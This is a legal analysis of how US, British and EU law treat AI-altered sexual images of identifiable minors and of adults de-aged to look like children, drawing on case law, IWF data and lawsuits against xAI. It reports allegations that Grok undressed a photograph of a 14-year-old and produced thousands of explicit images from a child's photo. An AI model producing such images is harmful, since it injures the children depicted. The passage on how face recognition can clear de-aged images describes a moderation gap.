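The Westfield victim who sued her classmate described the girls in her complaint as "identifiable minors", a term that federal law defines. Congress added it to the child pornography statute in 1996. It lets prosecutors treat an altered photograph of a real child as child pornography even if the child did nothing sexual. The statute has a separate rule for computer-made images that only look like a child, so federal law has one test based on identity and another based on appearance.

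### The statute, clause by clause

Under section 2256(8) of the U.S. Code, child pornography is a visual depiction of "sexually explicit conduct" that meets any one of three conditions:

- (A) A real minor engaged in the conduct during production. This covers ordinary photographs and films of abuse.
- (B) The picture is digital or computer-made and is "indistinguishable" from one of a minor engaging in the conduct.
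- (C) Someone created, adapted or modified the picture so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in the conduct.

Condition (B) applies if an ordinary person viewing the image would conclude that it shows an actual minor. It excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, however lifelike. It also uses a narrower list of conduct than (A) and (C). For example, simulated intercourse counts under (B) only if it is lascivious and exposes the genitals, breast or pubic area.

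Condition (C), the identifiable-minor rule, depends on a real person's age. A person qualifies if she was a minor when someone created or altered the image, or if someone used an image of her as a minor to make it, however old she is by then. A 16-year-old whose classmate edits her photograph meets both tests. The 27-year-old woman with the photograph from age 14 meets only the second, which is the basis for prosecutions over old photographs. Had the Lancaster case been federal, the second test would also have settled the question about the sixtieth victim. If she was 17 in the source photograph, she would have qualified even though she turned 18 before the boys edited it.

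The person must also be recognisable as an actual person by face, likeness or some other distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark, so an image can meet this requirement even if the face is cropped out. Prosecutors don't have to prove the person's identity, but they must show that the image contains a real, recognisable person who was a minor at one of the relevant times. If the source photograph shows a six-year-old, it may be enough by itself. If it shows a girl who could be 17 or 19, prosecutors will in practice need to find her.

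"Identifiable minor" is a defined term that includes anyone whose image as a minor was used to make the picture. The picture therefore only has to appear to show that person, whose apparent age in the result is irrelevant. This largely answers the argument a defence lawyer might make that a girl's face on a convincingly adult body doesn't "appear" to show a minor. The condition also doesn't require a convincing fake, so in that respect it is broader than the Spanish provision in the Almendralejo case, which covers only realistic images.

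Congress nearly merged the two tests. A bill backed by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) would have counted "virtually indistinguishable" images under the definition of an identifiable minor. The final law instead put that phrase in the lookalike rule and left the older definition unchanged. The separation matters because one rule allows a defence that the other does not.

### The defences and when they fail

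The offences and defences are in a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, *§ 2252A*. Receiving or distributing child pornography carries five to 20 years in prison for a first offence. Possession carries up to ten years, or up to 20 if an image involves a child who is prepubescent or under 12.

A person accused of either can raise one of two affirmative defences, for which the accused must put forward the evidence. The adult-performer defence applies if the people engaged in the sexual conduct were real and were all adults at the time. The no-actual-minor defence applies if no actual minor was used to produce the image. The accused must normally give notice of the defence at least 14 days before trial, including the substance of any expert evidence.

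A defendant charged under the identifiable-minor rule cannot use the defence that no actual minor was used to produce the image. Otherwise, a man who had pasted a girl's face onto an adult's body might claim that he had used only her photograph and not the girl herself.

The bar doesn't mention the adult-performer defence, however. The same man could argue that only the adults in the original pornography engaged in sexual conduct for his picture, and the defence, read literally, might cover him. Courts would probably reject that reading because it would exempt one of the most obvious kinds of altered image, but the federal opinions discussed below don't address it.

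Prosecutors have been able to avoid the problem in some cases since 2008, when Congress created a separate offence for adapted or modified depictions of an identifiable minor. Neither defence applies to it. It is also the more lenient charge, with a maximum of 15 years and no minimum. It covers people who distribute such an image or produce one intending to distribute it. Someone who makes an image and keeps it can face only the possession charge, where the problem remains.

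### An adult made to look like a child

Suppose an editor takes a photograph of the woman at 27 and turns it into a sexually explicit image in which she looks about ten. The identifiable-minor rule doesn't apply, because she was an adult both in the source photograph and when he edited it. The lookalike rule probably does, if the image is realistic and shows conduct on the narrower list. But the editor can raise the no-actual-minor defence by showing that she was 27 in the source photograph.

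In effect, the law presumes from a picture's appearance that it involves a child, then lets the accused rebut this with facts about the real person. That seems fair to the editor, who knows which photograph he used. It is harder on someone who only downloaded the result and may not know who the woman is or be able to prove her age.

The outcome is less certain if she is famous. An ordinary person who recognises a well-known actress of 27 may not conclude that the picture shows an actual minor, in which case the lookalike rule doesn't apply. Another viewer might take it for a real picture from her childhood. The statute doesn't specify how much the ordinary person should know.

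The definition also leaves unclear what counts as using a person's "image as a minor". If the editor used a childhood photograph to make the younger face more accurate, the woman becomes an identifiable minor, and the editor can no longer argue that no actual minor was involved. The answer is less clear if the editor used an AI model that had pictures of her as a child in its training data, which is quite possible for a former child actor. A prosecutor could argue that the model used those pictures to create the result. The defence would answer that Congress meant a particular photograph that someone altered. None of the rulings below decides the point.

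Two other offences could apply to the de-aged picture. One is promoting or distributing material in a way intended to make others believe that it shows an actual minor in sexually explicit conduct. Neither defence is available for this offence, so an editor who presents the picture as one of a real child could be guilty even though the woman is 27. The other is an obscenity offence in the U.S. Code's *§ 1466A* (2010), which covers some images that appear to be of a minor, as well as obscene depictions of minors who may not exist. British law covers such a picture more directly, based on the predominant impression it conveys.

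### What the Supreme Court left open

The lookalike rule has its present form because the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version. The First Amendment's protection of speech doesn't cover child pornography. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court gave several reasons for that exception, including the abuse involved in producing the material and the lasting harm to children when it circulates. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession too, on similar grounds.

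In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, even if no child was involved. Justice Duggan's opinion in *State v. Zidel* (2008) sets out the four arguments the government made for the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The government argued that offenders might use such images to seduce children, or might act on the desires that the images encourage. It also argued that the images might sustain the market for pictures of real abuse, and that they made it harder to prove that a given picture showed a real child. The Supreme Court rejected all four arguments. It held that *Ferber* was about how the material was made, not what it communicated, and that an image made without a child "records no crime and creates no victims by its production".

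The ban had also covered films with adult actors who looked young. In *Ferber*, the Court had suggested using such actors as a lawful alternative to children, which helps explain why the law now has a defence for adult performers. But those actors had agreed to appear, and the Court didn't consider a woman whose photograph someone else had edited to make her look childlike. Her objection would concern her own reputation and privacy more than the protection of children.

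The Court also did not rule on altered photographs of real children, because the challengers had not contested the identifiable-minor rule. It observed only that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*. That remark did not bind lower courts, which still had to decide whether child pornography loses First Amendment protection only because producing it involves abuse, or also because the finished picture harms the child it seems to show.

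### A child's face on an adult's body

New Hampshire's highest court decided *State v. Zidel* on the narrower ground and reversed the defendant's convictions on nine counts of possession. The defendant, a photographer at a summer camp, had put the heads of girls under 16 on the bodies of naked adult women in sexual scenes. He accepted the facts and disputed only whether the law could punish him, so no jury heard the case.

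The adult bodies were central to that result. According to Duggan, no part of the images recorded the abuse of a child, so keeping them caused the girls no "demonstrable harm". The girls didn't know the pictures existed. Distributing the pictures might harm them, but that would be a separate act, and the state couldn't punish possession just because it might lead to distribution. The court didn't decide whether a ban on distribution would be valid, and the photographer didn't claim it would be unconstitutional.

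The facts do not fit this reasoning well. The camp director found the images because the photographer had handed him the disc that contained them. The images had left private possession without being formally published, as in Lancaster, where a boy apparently sent an image to the wrong chat room. Justice Hicks dissented on a more basic point, writing that "a child need not actually engage in the sexual activity depicted" to be a victim of exploitation, according to the Sun Journal (2008).

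Federal appeals courts, known as circuits, each set precedent for a group of states. Most of those that have decided the question have sided with the prosecution. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, did so in *US v. Hotaling* (Restani, 2011). John Hotaling had put the faces of six girls on adult bodies. He took one girl's pictures from a computer he was repairing for her family, and the others from photographs by his daughters and their friends. There was no evidence that he had distributed the edited images, but he had labelled many of them with the girls' real first names and prepared some for a website.

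Restani found that the girls risked damage to their reputations and suffered psychologically from knowing that a trusted adult had exploited their images. She gave the adult bodies almost no weight because the girls were the only recognisable people in the pictures. She distinguished *Zidel* on the grounds that names had been added and pictures had been prepared for the web. That leaves some doubt about whether the ruling covers an unlabelled image that its maker never meant to share, although the opinion concludes generally that the First Amendment doesn't protect sexually explicit images using the faces of actual minors.

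In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit allowed a civil suit over images that a lawyer had made and used in court as an expert witness. He faced a $300,000 civil penalty, according to Katz Justice's *8th Circuit follows 6th Circuit in denying 1st Amendment protection* (2014), though federal prosecutors agreed to a diversion arrangement instead of a trial. His purpose was very different from Hotaling's, but the court relied on the same reputational and emotional harm to children. It also thought that banning altered pictures of real children posed little danger to literature or art.

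The Eighth Circuit gave more weight to the adult body. Jeffrey Anderson had put an 11-year-old girl's face on a picture of two adults having sex and sent it to her on Facebook. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court had described the exception for child pornography as rooted in the crime of abusing children to produce it. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Jeffrey A. Anderson*, Colloton (2014) concluded that the exception didn't cover Anderson's picture, since nobody had abused a child to make it. He contrasted it with an earlier case in which both the face and the naked body belonged to minors.

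Colloton still upheld the conviction, for which Anderson had received ten years. Under a test called strict scrutiny, a law may restrict protected speech if it serves a compelling interest and no less restrictive measure would do. Colloton held that the law met this test because the picture harmed the girl directly, whether or not it looked real and however few people saw it. In the Eighth Circuit, then, such an image is protected speech if the body is an adult's, but a person who distributes it can still be convicted. The court didn't have to decide whether someone who only possessed one could be.

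In *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (Costa, 2020), the Fifth Circuit considered a possession charge from Texas. A computer technician had found altered images on Mecham's machine, and a police search turned up more than 30,000 files with the faces of four children in his family, who were four, five, ten and 16 in the source photographs. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect such images, because they depict an identifiable child and threaten the child's reputation and emotional wellbeing.

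Costa didn't think a short passage in a case about animals could have overturned decades of decisions on children. He also pointed out that many convictions for real child pornography involve no further abuse. One man filmed his stepdaughters with a hidden bathroom camera and cropped the pictures to their genitals. If only records of sexual abuse lost protection, as Mecham argued, convictions like his might fail too. This is the best argument against the Eighth Circuit's reading, because it shows that the law already punishes harm from the picture itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear Mecham's appeal, so the circuits still disagree.

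Mecham was guilty because of the girls' actual ages, but the adult bodies in the images still affected his sentence. The trial judge had given him 97 months, using a guideline that increases the penalty for sadistic images. Costa sent the case back for a new sentence, with a recommended range of 63 to 78 months. Sex with a young child would have counted as causing pain, but these bodies were obviously adult. The test is how an objective viewer would see the picture, so an editor could still face the increase if the body reasonably appeared to be a young child's.

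In a law review note, Jason (2025) proposes a different justification based on human dignity, which would allow states to ban sexual images of identifiable minors even if the child never learns of them. This answers *Zidel*'s objection about girls who don't know the images exist, but it is hard to limit to children. A fake nude of an adult made without her consent also violates her dignity, and the same logic might justify punishing people who only keep one.

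### Private possession after *Anderegg*

On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing obscene AI images of children who do not exist. Prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of making the images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, keeping them at home and sending some to a minor. According to the opinion reproduced in law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the trial judge had dismissed the possession charge but left the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor in place, and the government appealed the dismissal.

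The appeal judges relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne* made an exception for images of real children, but the government conceded that Anderegg's pictures did not show a real child and could not be linked to one. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying rulings that predate modern image generators, and two of the three asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

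The ruling doesn't legalise keeping altered photographs of real children, which a footnote in the opinion distinguishes. But it does make it more pressing to settle whether people have a right to keep such images privately at home. Costa had noted that Mecham never claimed that right, and expressly left the argument for another case. A future defendant will probably make it, and in the Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits would have to overcome rulings that treat altered images much like real child pornography.

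The de-aged woman of 27 falls between the two situations. If an editor keeps an obscene version of her picture at home, his case is close to Anderegg's because no child is involved. But she is real and recognisable, and the court in Anderegg had no reason to consider an injury to an identifiable adult.

### Plain nudity and the Take It Down Act

All these cases involved explicit sexual scenes or poses. Nudify tools often produce an image of a girl in the same pose as in the source photograph but without clothes, which may not be child pornography under federal law. The statutory list of sexually explicit conduct covers intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area. It does not include nudity alone or bare breasts alone.

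Congress declared in 1994 that an image of a clothed child can be a lascivious exhibition if the photographer exhibits the child in a lascivious manner. The hidden-camera case suggests that framing can be enough even when the child is doing nothing sexual. A prosecutor might argue that a person who fabricates a girl's genitals in order to display them has made the exhibition lascivious, whatever her pose. The defence would say that the result is still plain nudity, much as lawyers for one of the Lancaster boys argued under Pennsylvania law. The prosecutor's argument wouldn't apply if the fake showed only her bare chest.

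The Take It Down Act of 2025 fills much of this gap. Its definition of an intimate image includes uncovered genitals and, after puberty, a bare female nipple, even if the exhibition isn't lascivious. A boy who posts a fabricated nude of a classmate to humiliate her can therefore be guilty even if the image isn't child pornography. The Act generally doesn't cover swimwear and lingerie edits.

In other respects the Act is narrower than the child pornography statute. It punishes publishing a fake or threatening to publish one, but not making or keeping one. The fake must also pass for an authentic image, whereas under the statute even a crude composite can show an identifiable minor.

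The two laws also have different age rules. The Act's rules for minors apply when the person depicted "is a minor", and it has no equivalent to the clause about a person "whose image as a minor was used". If someone publishes a fabricated nude based on the photograph of the woman at 14, she seems to count as an adult because she is now 27, so the Act's conditions on consent and harm would apply. If the image is sexually explicit, publishing it could also be distribution of child pornography.

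The adult rules would also cover a de-aged picture of her, since apparent age is irrelevant under the Act. That avoids the First Amendment difficulty over images that involve no child, because the offence protects the woman and doesn't depend on treating her as a child. An editor might object that nobody would mistake a picture of a ten-year-old for an authentic image of a woman of 27. She could reply that it passes for an authentic picture from her childhood.

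Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. This duty is the same for adults and minors, so the platform can act without determining the person's age.

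## Adult celebrities made to look like children

By 2023, offenders were sharing sexual images in which AI had made adult celebrities look like children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, reported the practice that October. An identity-anchored test clears a picture that makes a 30-year-old singer look nine, because she is an adult on every date the test could use. British and EU law cover such pictures because they go by apparent age, although the EU lets its member states make an exception that may exempt these pictures.

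### What the IWF found and what it has not counted

The IWF studied a single dark web forum dedicated to child sexual abuse. Users posted 20,254 AI images there in one month, according to the news site DIGIT. The IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) covers 11,108 images from September 2023. Analysts judged 2,978 of them (27%) to be illegal under UK law, including 2,562 realistic enough that the law would have to treat them like photographs. The other 416 presumably fell under a separate British law on non-photographic images such as drawings and cartoons. All these figures come from one forum of offenders, so they don't show how often AI images in general are illegal.

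The IWF mentioned de-aged celebrities among its findings but did not give a number for them, then or in its later figures. They may have made up a handful of the 2,978 illegal images or several hundred. The IWF's *Paedophiles are using AI to ‘de-age’ female film stars into kids* (2023), a summary of press coverage, adds only that most targets were female singers and film stars. The IWF did not name them.

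The same summary mentions that forum users had also manipulated images of child actors to make them sexual. An identity-anchored test works well for a 12-year-old actor because her date of birth is probably public. Counting her and a 30-year-old singer together as "celebrities" would combine the test's easiest cases with the ones it gets wrong. Some adult stars were child actors, and an edit of a photograph from that time is a different case because the star was a minor in the source photograph.

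The IWF's yearly data don't include the forum study. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* lists 7,063 realistic images and videos for 2024. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) lists 8,029 for 2025, up 14%. Videos accounted for all of that growth, rising from 13 to 3,443, while still images fell by about a third, to 4,586. These totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, so neither change reliably measures how much material exists.

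For still images, the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* breaks the 2025 figures down by severity, sex and age, and puts 44% of the images in the group aged seven to ten. These are apparent ages, since analysts usually have only the picture to go on. An adult singer edited to look nine would be counted in the same group if nobody recognised her. An unknown number of the "children" in these statistics may therefore be adults.

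Counting these images would require analysts to recognise an adult from a childlike version of her face. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that analysts often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. That knowledge helps little with a singer who has never appeared in abuse images. In 2024, analysts also recorded an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata suggested it was, so they may have logged some de-aged pictures as ordinary photographs of girls.

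Real minors are easier to count when they report nude or sexual images of themselves, which under-18s in the UK can do through a service called Report Remove. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Adults who have been de-aged in a picture can't use the service, even if they look like children in it. In October 2026, the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

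### How a correct identification leads to the wrong answer

Suppose a platform's age classifier flags a sexual image because the person in it looks about nine, and the platform then uses face recognition to try to identify her. If recognition fails, the platform blocks the picture based on the classifier's result. But if it identifies her as a 30-year-old singer, a system that trusts dates of birth over looks would clear the picture. Such a system would make this mistake more often if its software recognised more public figures.

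Checking the singer's age on a different date doesn't help here, although it did with the photograph of the woman at 14. The singer may have been 28 in the source photograph. There may also be no single source photograph, since an image generator can draw on many pictures of a famous face. Unless some of them date from her childhood, she was an adult in all of them.

One remedy is to let recognition add reasons for blocking a picture but never remove them. But some adult performers look under 18, and a platform that ignored their dates of birth would block lawful, genuine photographs of them. A date of birth should count in a picture's favour only if the youthful look is the person's own, so the platform also needs to know whether someone has edited the picture.

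### The British rule

British law makes almost the same distinction, with one rule for photographs and another for pseudo-photographs. Under section 2 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978*, a court treats the person in an ordinary photograph as a child if the evidence as a whole suggests that they were under 18 when it was taken. That evidence can include the photograph itself and a birth certificate. If the certificate shows that the person was 22, the photograph isn't an offence under the Act, however young they look.

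Under section 7, if a pseudo-photograph conveys the impression that the person shown is a child, the court must treat it as showing a child "for all purposes of this Act". Someone who de-ages a picture of a 30-year-old woman can therefore be guilty even if they prove her age.

A picture counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some features are an adult's. This matters because de-aging can be incomplete. An edit that gives the singer a child's face and build but leaves a tattoo her fans would recognise could still count as showing a child. The outcome is less predictable if only the face looks childlike, since a jury might reasonably think the adult body dominates.

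The singer's fame shouldn't help the defence under the British wording, though it might under the US lookalike rule. The British wording concerns the impression the image conveys, so it doesn't require anyone to be fooled. A juror can know that the singer is 30 and still find that the picture shows her as a child.

The Act also covers more kinds of image than US federal law does. The British standard is indecency, which includes sexual posing without any sexual act. According to the IWF, nude or partly nude posing of that kind accounted for 64% of the illegal AI images in its 2025 data. Section 7 also covers images that don't look like photographs but were derived from them, and the impression test applies to these too. A de-aged photograph filtered to look like a painting would therefore still fall under the Act, though it might fall outside the US lookalike rule.

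Keeping the picture at home is not in itself a defence. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* refers to a companion offence of possession in section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. In the United States, the Anderegg ruling leaves the legality of private possession open to argument.

The impression test also removes a possible excuse. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse came from AI and doesn't show a real child. He could also claim that the girl in a picture is a de-aged adult. If the law used only an identity-anchored test, prosecutors might have to find her to disprove this. In Britain the claim wouldn't defeat a charge over the image, because the girl's actual age makes it illegal if it is a real photograph, and her apparent age does if it is an edit. The claim might still help him against a separate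 charge of abusing her.

The rule is harder to apply when an edit removes only a few years, because jurors could easily disagree about whether a singer who looks about 17 looks like a child.

It is also unclear how much editing turns a photograph into a pseudo-photograph, because the Act sets no threshold. An unedited nude photograph of a 19-year-old who looks 16 is lawful under the Act because her actual age is what counts. A court would presumably still call it a photograph if someone only brightened it, but might call it a pseudo-photograph if someone smoothed her skin and softened her jaw. Her apparent age would then determine whether the image is lawful.

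### The EU rule and its revision

Article 2 of the EU's 2011 directive covers a de-aged celebrity as a "person appearing to be a child". Article 5(7) lets member states exempt cases where the person was in fact an adult "at the time of depiction". The full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database.

That phrase was ambiguous for the photograph of the woman at 14, but the singer was an adult both when the source photograph was taken and when it was edited. A country that uses the option in full could therefore exempt her picture, and the maker would benefit from proving who she is.

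The exemption's wording doesn't distinguish between a staged photograph of an adult who naturally looks young and a de-aged picture, even though in the de-aged picture the editor added the youthful look that makes it objectionable.

Prosecutors might avoid the exemption because it applies only to the clause on people who appear to be children. The definition in Article 2 separately covers realistic images of a child, and a prosecutor could argue that a convincing picture of the singer at nine is one, regardless of whose face the editor started from. The defence would reply that the directive defines a child as a person under 18, which she isn't. The prosecutor's reading would cover more de-aged pictures but leave the exemption with little effect on edited images.

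EU lawmakers have been revising the directive since 2024. The European Commission's proposal, as reproduced by EU Monitor, replaced the term "child pornography" with CSAM but kept the clause on people who appear to be children. The member states set out their negotiating position in the Council of the European Union's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2024). They supported adding "reproductions and representations" to the definition to cover deepfakes and later technologies. They also argued that CSAM can lead to further offending whether it shows "real or simply realistic" abuse, which is hard to reconcile with exempting a realistic picture of a child because the real woman in it is 30.

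Parliament adopted its own position by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2025). Negotiators from both institutions reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) highlights new offences involving technology and longer periods for prosecuting crimes. The IWF (2026) welcomed the agreement, saying it would close "critical gaps" that had let offenders exploit new technologies and inconsistencies between national laws.

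The deal's most publicised changes don't settle the question of de-aged adults. The summary in The Brussels Times doesn't mention adults who appear to be children. BILL's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, an automated legislative tracker, lists an exception for authorised public-interest organisations among the changes to Article 5, but not the existing option for adults. If the final directive keeps that option, the same de-aged picture could remain a child abuse offence in one member state but not another. If the directive drops it, every member state would have to treat the picture as CSAM.

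The revision is not yet law. BILL records that the responsible European Parliament committee approved the deal on 4 November 2026, and that Parliament and the Council still have to adopt it formally. National governments would then have three years to change their criminal codes, so the new rules may not apply everywhere until late 2029 or later. Until then, the 2011 directive and its optional exemption remain in force.

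The EU's 2024 directive on sexual deepfakes may still protect the singer in a country that uses the exemption, once that country has put the directive into law. Rigotti et al. (2025), in *Overlapping offences, divergent logics*, point out that this directive leaves the child abuse directive unaffected, and they question how well the two can work together. They are concerned with minors above the age of consent, but de-aged adults raise a similar problem. The 2024 directive would treat the singer's picture as a violation of her consent, while the child abuse directive might treat it as CSAM.

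### Whether anyone is harmed

The main objection to treating a de-aged picture as CSAM is that nobody abused a child to make it. The person depicted is an adult, so people who raise this objection would punish the editor under the rules for fakes of adults, if at all. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

The claim that no child was involved is sometimes false. The IWF reports that the AI models behind this material are often trained on images of real abuse victims. A picture from such a model depends partly on the abuse of children, even if the face in it belongs to a 30-year-old singer. But not every tool is trained this way, and a court usually can't tell from the finished picture how the model was trained. Training on abuse images is a good reason to punish people who build such models, but it can't justify a ban on every de-aged picture.

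#### Likeness to a child

A picture that makes an adult celebrity look like a child can have practical consequences even if no real child is involved. A police officer who doesn't recognise the celebrity may spend days looking for a girl who doesn't exist. The Internet Watch Foundation warned in 2023 that investigating artificial children could take analysts away from finding and protecting real ones. A test based on appearance suits this harm because the wasted effort depends on how real and how young the person looks. The argument is weaker when the celebrity is so famous that any officer would recognise them at once.

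A de-aged picture can also look like a particular child. A picture of a singer, for example, may resemble her at nine, or her daughter, whose schoolmates could recognise the likeness. Pictures of invented children resemble real ones only by coincidence. However, a de-aged picture resembles nobody if the software reconstructs the younger face badly.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child makes a broader argument, based on children's dignity. On this view, the picture is wrong because it puts a child in a sexual role, no matter whose face the editor used. Anyone who accepts this about wholly invented children should accept it about a de-aged adult, since the pictures may look identical. The objector will probably reject it in both cases, arguing that no individual child has lost anything.

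#### Normalisation

Police and child protection bodies argue that such images encourage abuse of real children. When the IWF published its forum study, Ian Critchley, then the child protection lead for Britain's police chiefs, said that AI images normalise the abuse of real children. Deborah Denis ran the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works with people worried about their sexual thoughts towards children. She said that viewing such images "reinforces the attraction". In 2026, Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency told the IWF that the material "fuels and escalates offending".

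These people know far more about offenders than most critics of the law, but they mainly see those who have been caught or have asked for help. Their statements don't show how many viewers go on to abuse a child or whether those people would have done so anyway. The Council of the European Union cites unnamed research for its view that accessing CSAM is "often the first step towards hands-on abuse". Even if most abusers viewed such material first, that wouldn't mean most viewers go on to abuse a child.

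Normalisation is therefore a plausible reason for a ban, but these statements don't show how large the effect is. The Supreme Court rejected much the same reasoning in *Ashcroft*, while EU governments consider it strong enough to help justify their law. Neither side's evidence is specific to de-aged celebrities. If normalisation occurs, it presumably depends on viewers seeing a child, so the singer's actual age would matter little.

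#### Harm to the adult

The harm to the singer herself is the easiest to establish. Someone has made a sexual picture of her without her consent, and her fame may make it spread further. Being made to look like a child could make the harm worse, especially if she was abused as a child. If she ever finds out, she would also have to live with knowing that people are using her face in an offenders' forum.

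The injury to her means the picture has a victim, but it doesn't show that the picture should count as CSAM. The same injury could justify an offence that protects adults, perhaps with a higher penalty for de-aging, and there would be no such injury if she had agreed to the edit. To explain why the law should treat her picture as one of a child, supporters of the British rule need to rely on the likeness, the risk to real children or both.

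A harder case for them is a woman of 30 who de-ages a sexual picture of herself and shows it to nobody. She has consented, no officer will search for a missing girl, and she is unlikely to encourage others to abuse children. Section 7 contains no exception for her, so she could apparently be guilty of making an indecent pseudo-photograph, although prosecutors might see no public interest in charging her.

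The EU's exemption would let a country avoid criminalising an adult who edits her own photograph to look like a child, but in its full form it would also protect a stranger who did the same to a singer's photograph. A member state could presumably exempt only genuine photographs of adults who look young and edits that an adult makes of herself and keeps private. The offence would then still apply to anyone who de-ages another person.

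## Adults whose childhood photographs were edited

The de-aged singer was an adult in the source photograph. In each of three American cases, the source photograph showed a child who had grown up by the time of the edit. All three edits would pass a check of the subject's age today but fail a check of her age in the source photograph. Only the first case has gone to trial.

| Case | Age today | Age in the source photograph | Apparent age in the result | Standing |
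|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Tatum's school photograph | Adult (five women) | Elementary to high school age | Probably unchanged | Proved at trial |
| Ashley St. Clair | 27 | 14 | Probably about 14 | Alleged |
| Jane Doe 4 | In her 20s | About 11 | Child | Alleged |

### The school photograph in the Tatum case

David Tatum, a child psychiatrist in Charlotte, North Carolina, used an AI website to make nude versions of photographs of clothed minors. According to WCNC Charlotte's *How an innocent back-to-school photo turned into a federal child pornography conviction*, one of the photographs showed five girls on the first day of school decades earlier, and one of them had recently posted it online as a happy memory. FBI agents told the station that the faces were unchanged and the new bodies closely matched the proportions of the old ones. Many of the women learned as adults that a man they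 didn't know had altered the picture.

A federal jury convicted Tatum in May 2023 of producing, transporting and possessing child pornography, and the judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison. The school photograph contributed less to that result than WCNC Charlotte's headline suggests. The production count concerned a 2016 video that Tatum secretly recorded of a minor undressing and showering. *Charlotte Child Psychiatrist Is Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of North Carolina, lists the AI edits among the facts established at trial but doesn't tie them to a particular count. Tatum had other illegal images, so the jury could have convicted him of possession without the school photograph.

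The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence in September 2025. In *United States v. David Tatum*, Rushing (2025) dealt with one jury instruction, on what makes an image a "lascivious exhibition", and with the length of the sentence. The sentence increases she reviewed were based on Tatum's secret recordings and thousands of violent anime images. She never mentions the altered photographs in her opinion, which is unpublished and so doesn't bind later courts in the circuit. Prosecutors treated an edit of a decades-old photograph as child pornography, but no appeal court has ruled on that view in this case.

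Tatum also secretly filmed a patient who had turned 18 five days earlier. The trial judge still counted the recordings of her towards a longer sentence, because he found that Tatum had believed she was a minor and the sentencing guidelines include attempts. Rushing accepted that finding despite mixed evidence about what Tatum knew.

### St. Clair's suit against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, sued his company xAI (now SpaceXAI) in a New York state court on 15 January 2026, according to her lawyers, C.A. Goldberg. The case moved to federal court almost immediately. Delouya (2026), in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, reports her allegation that users of the social media platform X found photographs of her fully clothed at 14 and asked Grok to undress her, and that Grok did so. She also complains about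 sexual images of her as an adult.

Newsday gives a milder version, in which the altered photograph showed her at 14 in a bikini. If that is all she alleges about the photograph, the result may not be child pornography under federal law, which requires sexually explicit conduct. Her age in the source photograph would then help her case much less. But she is seeking compensation for emotional distress and loss of privacy, which an adult could also claim.

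Musk said that week that he knew of no "naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement and St. Clair's allegation could both be true, because a girl in a bikini isn't naked, and a 27-year-old woman isn't underage if only her current age counts.

The courts have so far dealt mainly with where to hear the case. In January the New York judge denied her a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, but told xAI to explain why he shouldn't grant relief. He also asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). By July she was trying to stop a transfer to Texas, but the court refused to pause it while she petitioned the Second Circuit, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports.

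xAI has also sued her in Texas for $75,000, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute there. St. Clair told Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex, is taking*, that the terms don't apply, because her claim is about images made of her without her consent and not about her own use of the platform. On 20 October 2026 a Texas federal judge refused to dismiss the company's suit, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. None of these rulings decides whether Grok made the images or which of her ages matters.

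### Jane Doe 4

In July 2026, Jane Doe 4, who lives in Wyoming, joined a proposed class action against xAI. Three Tennessee teenagers had filed the suit in March. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to turn one photograph of her at about 11 into some 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). According to the complaint, he also traded them online.

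Investigators searched the stepfather's devices and charged him with child exploitation offences. He died two days later, so no criminal court will test the evidence against him. IBTimes UK's *Woman Sues Over Stepfather's Use of Grok To Turn Her Childhood Photo* points out that his death leaves the company at the centre of the case.

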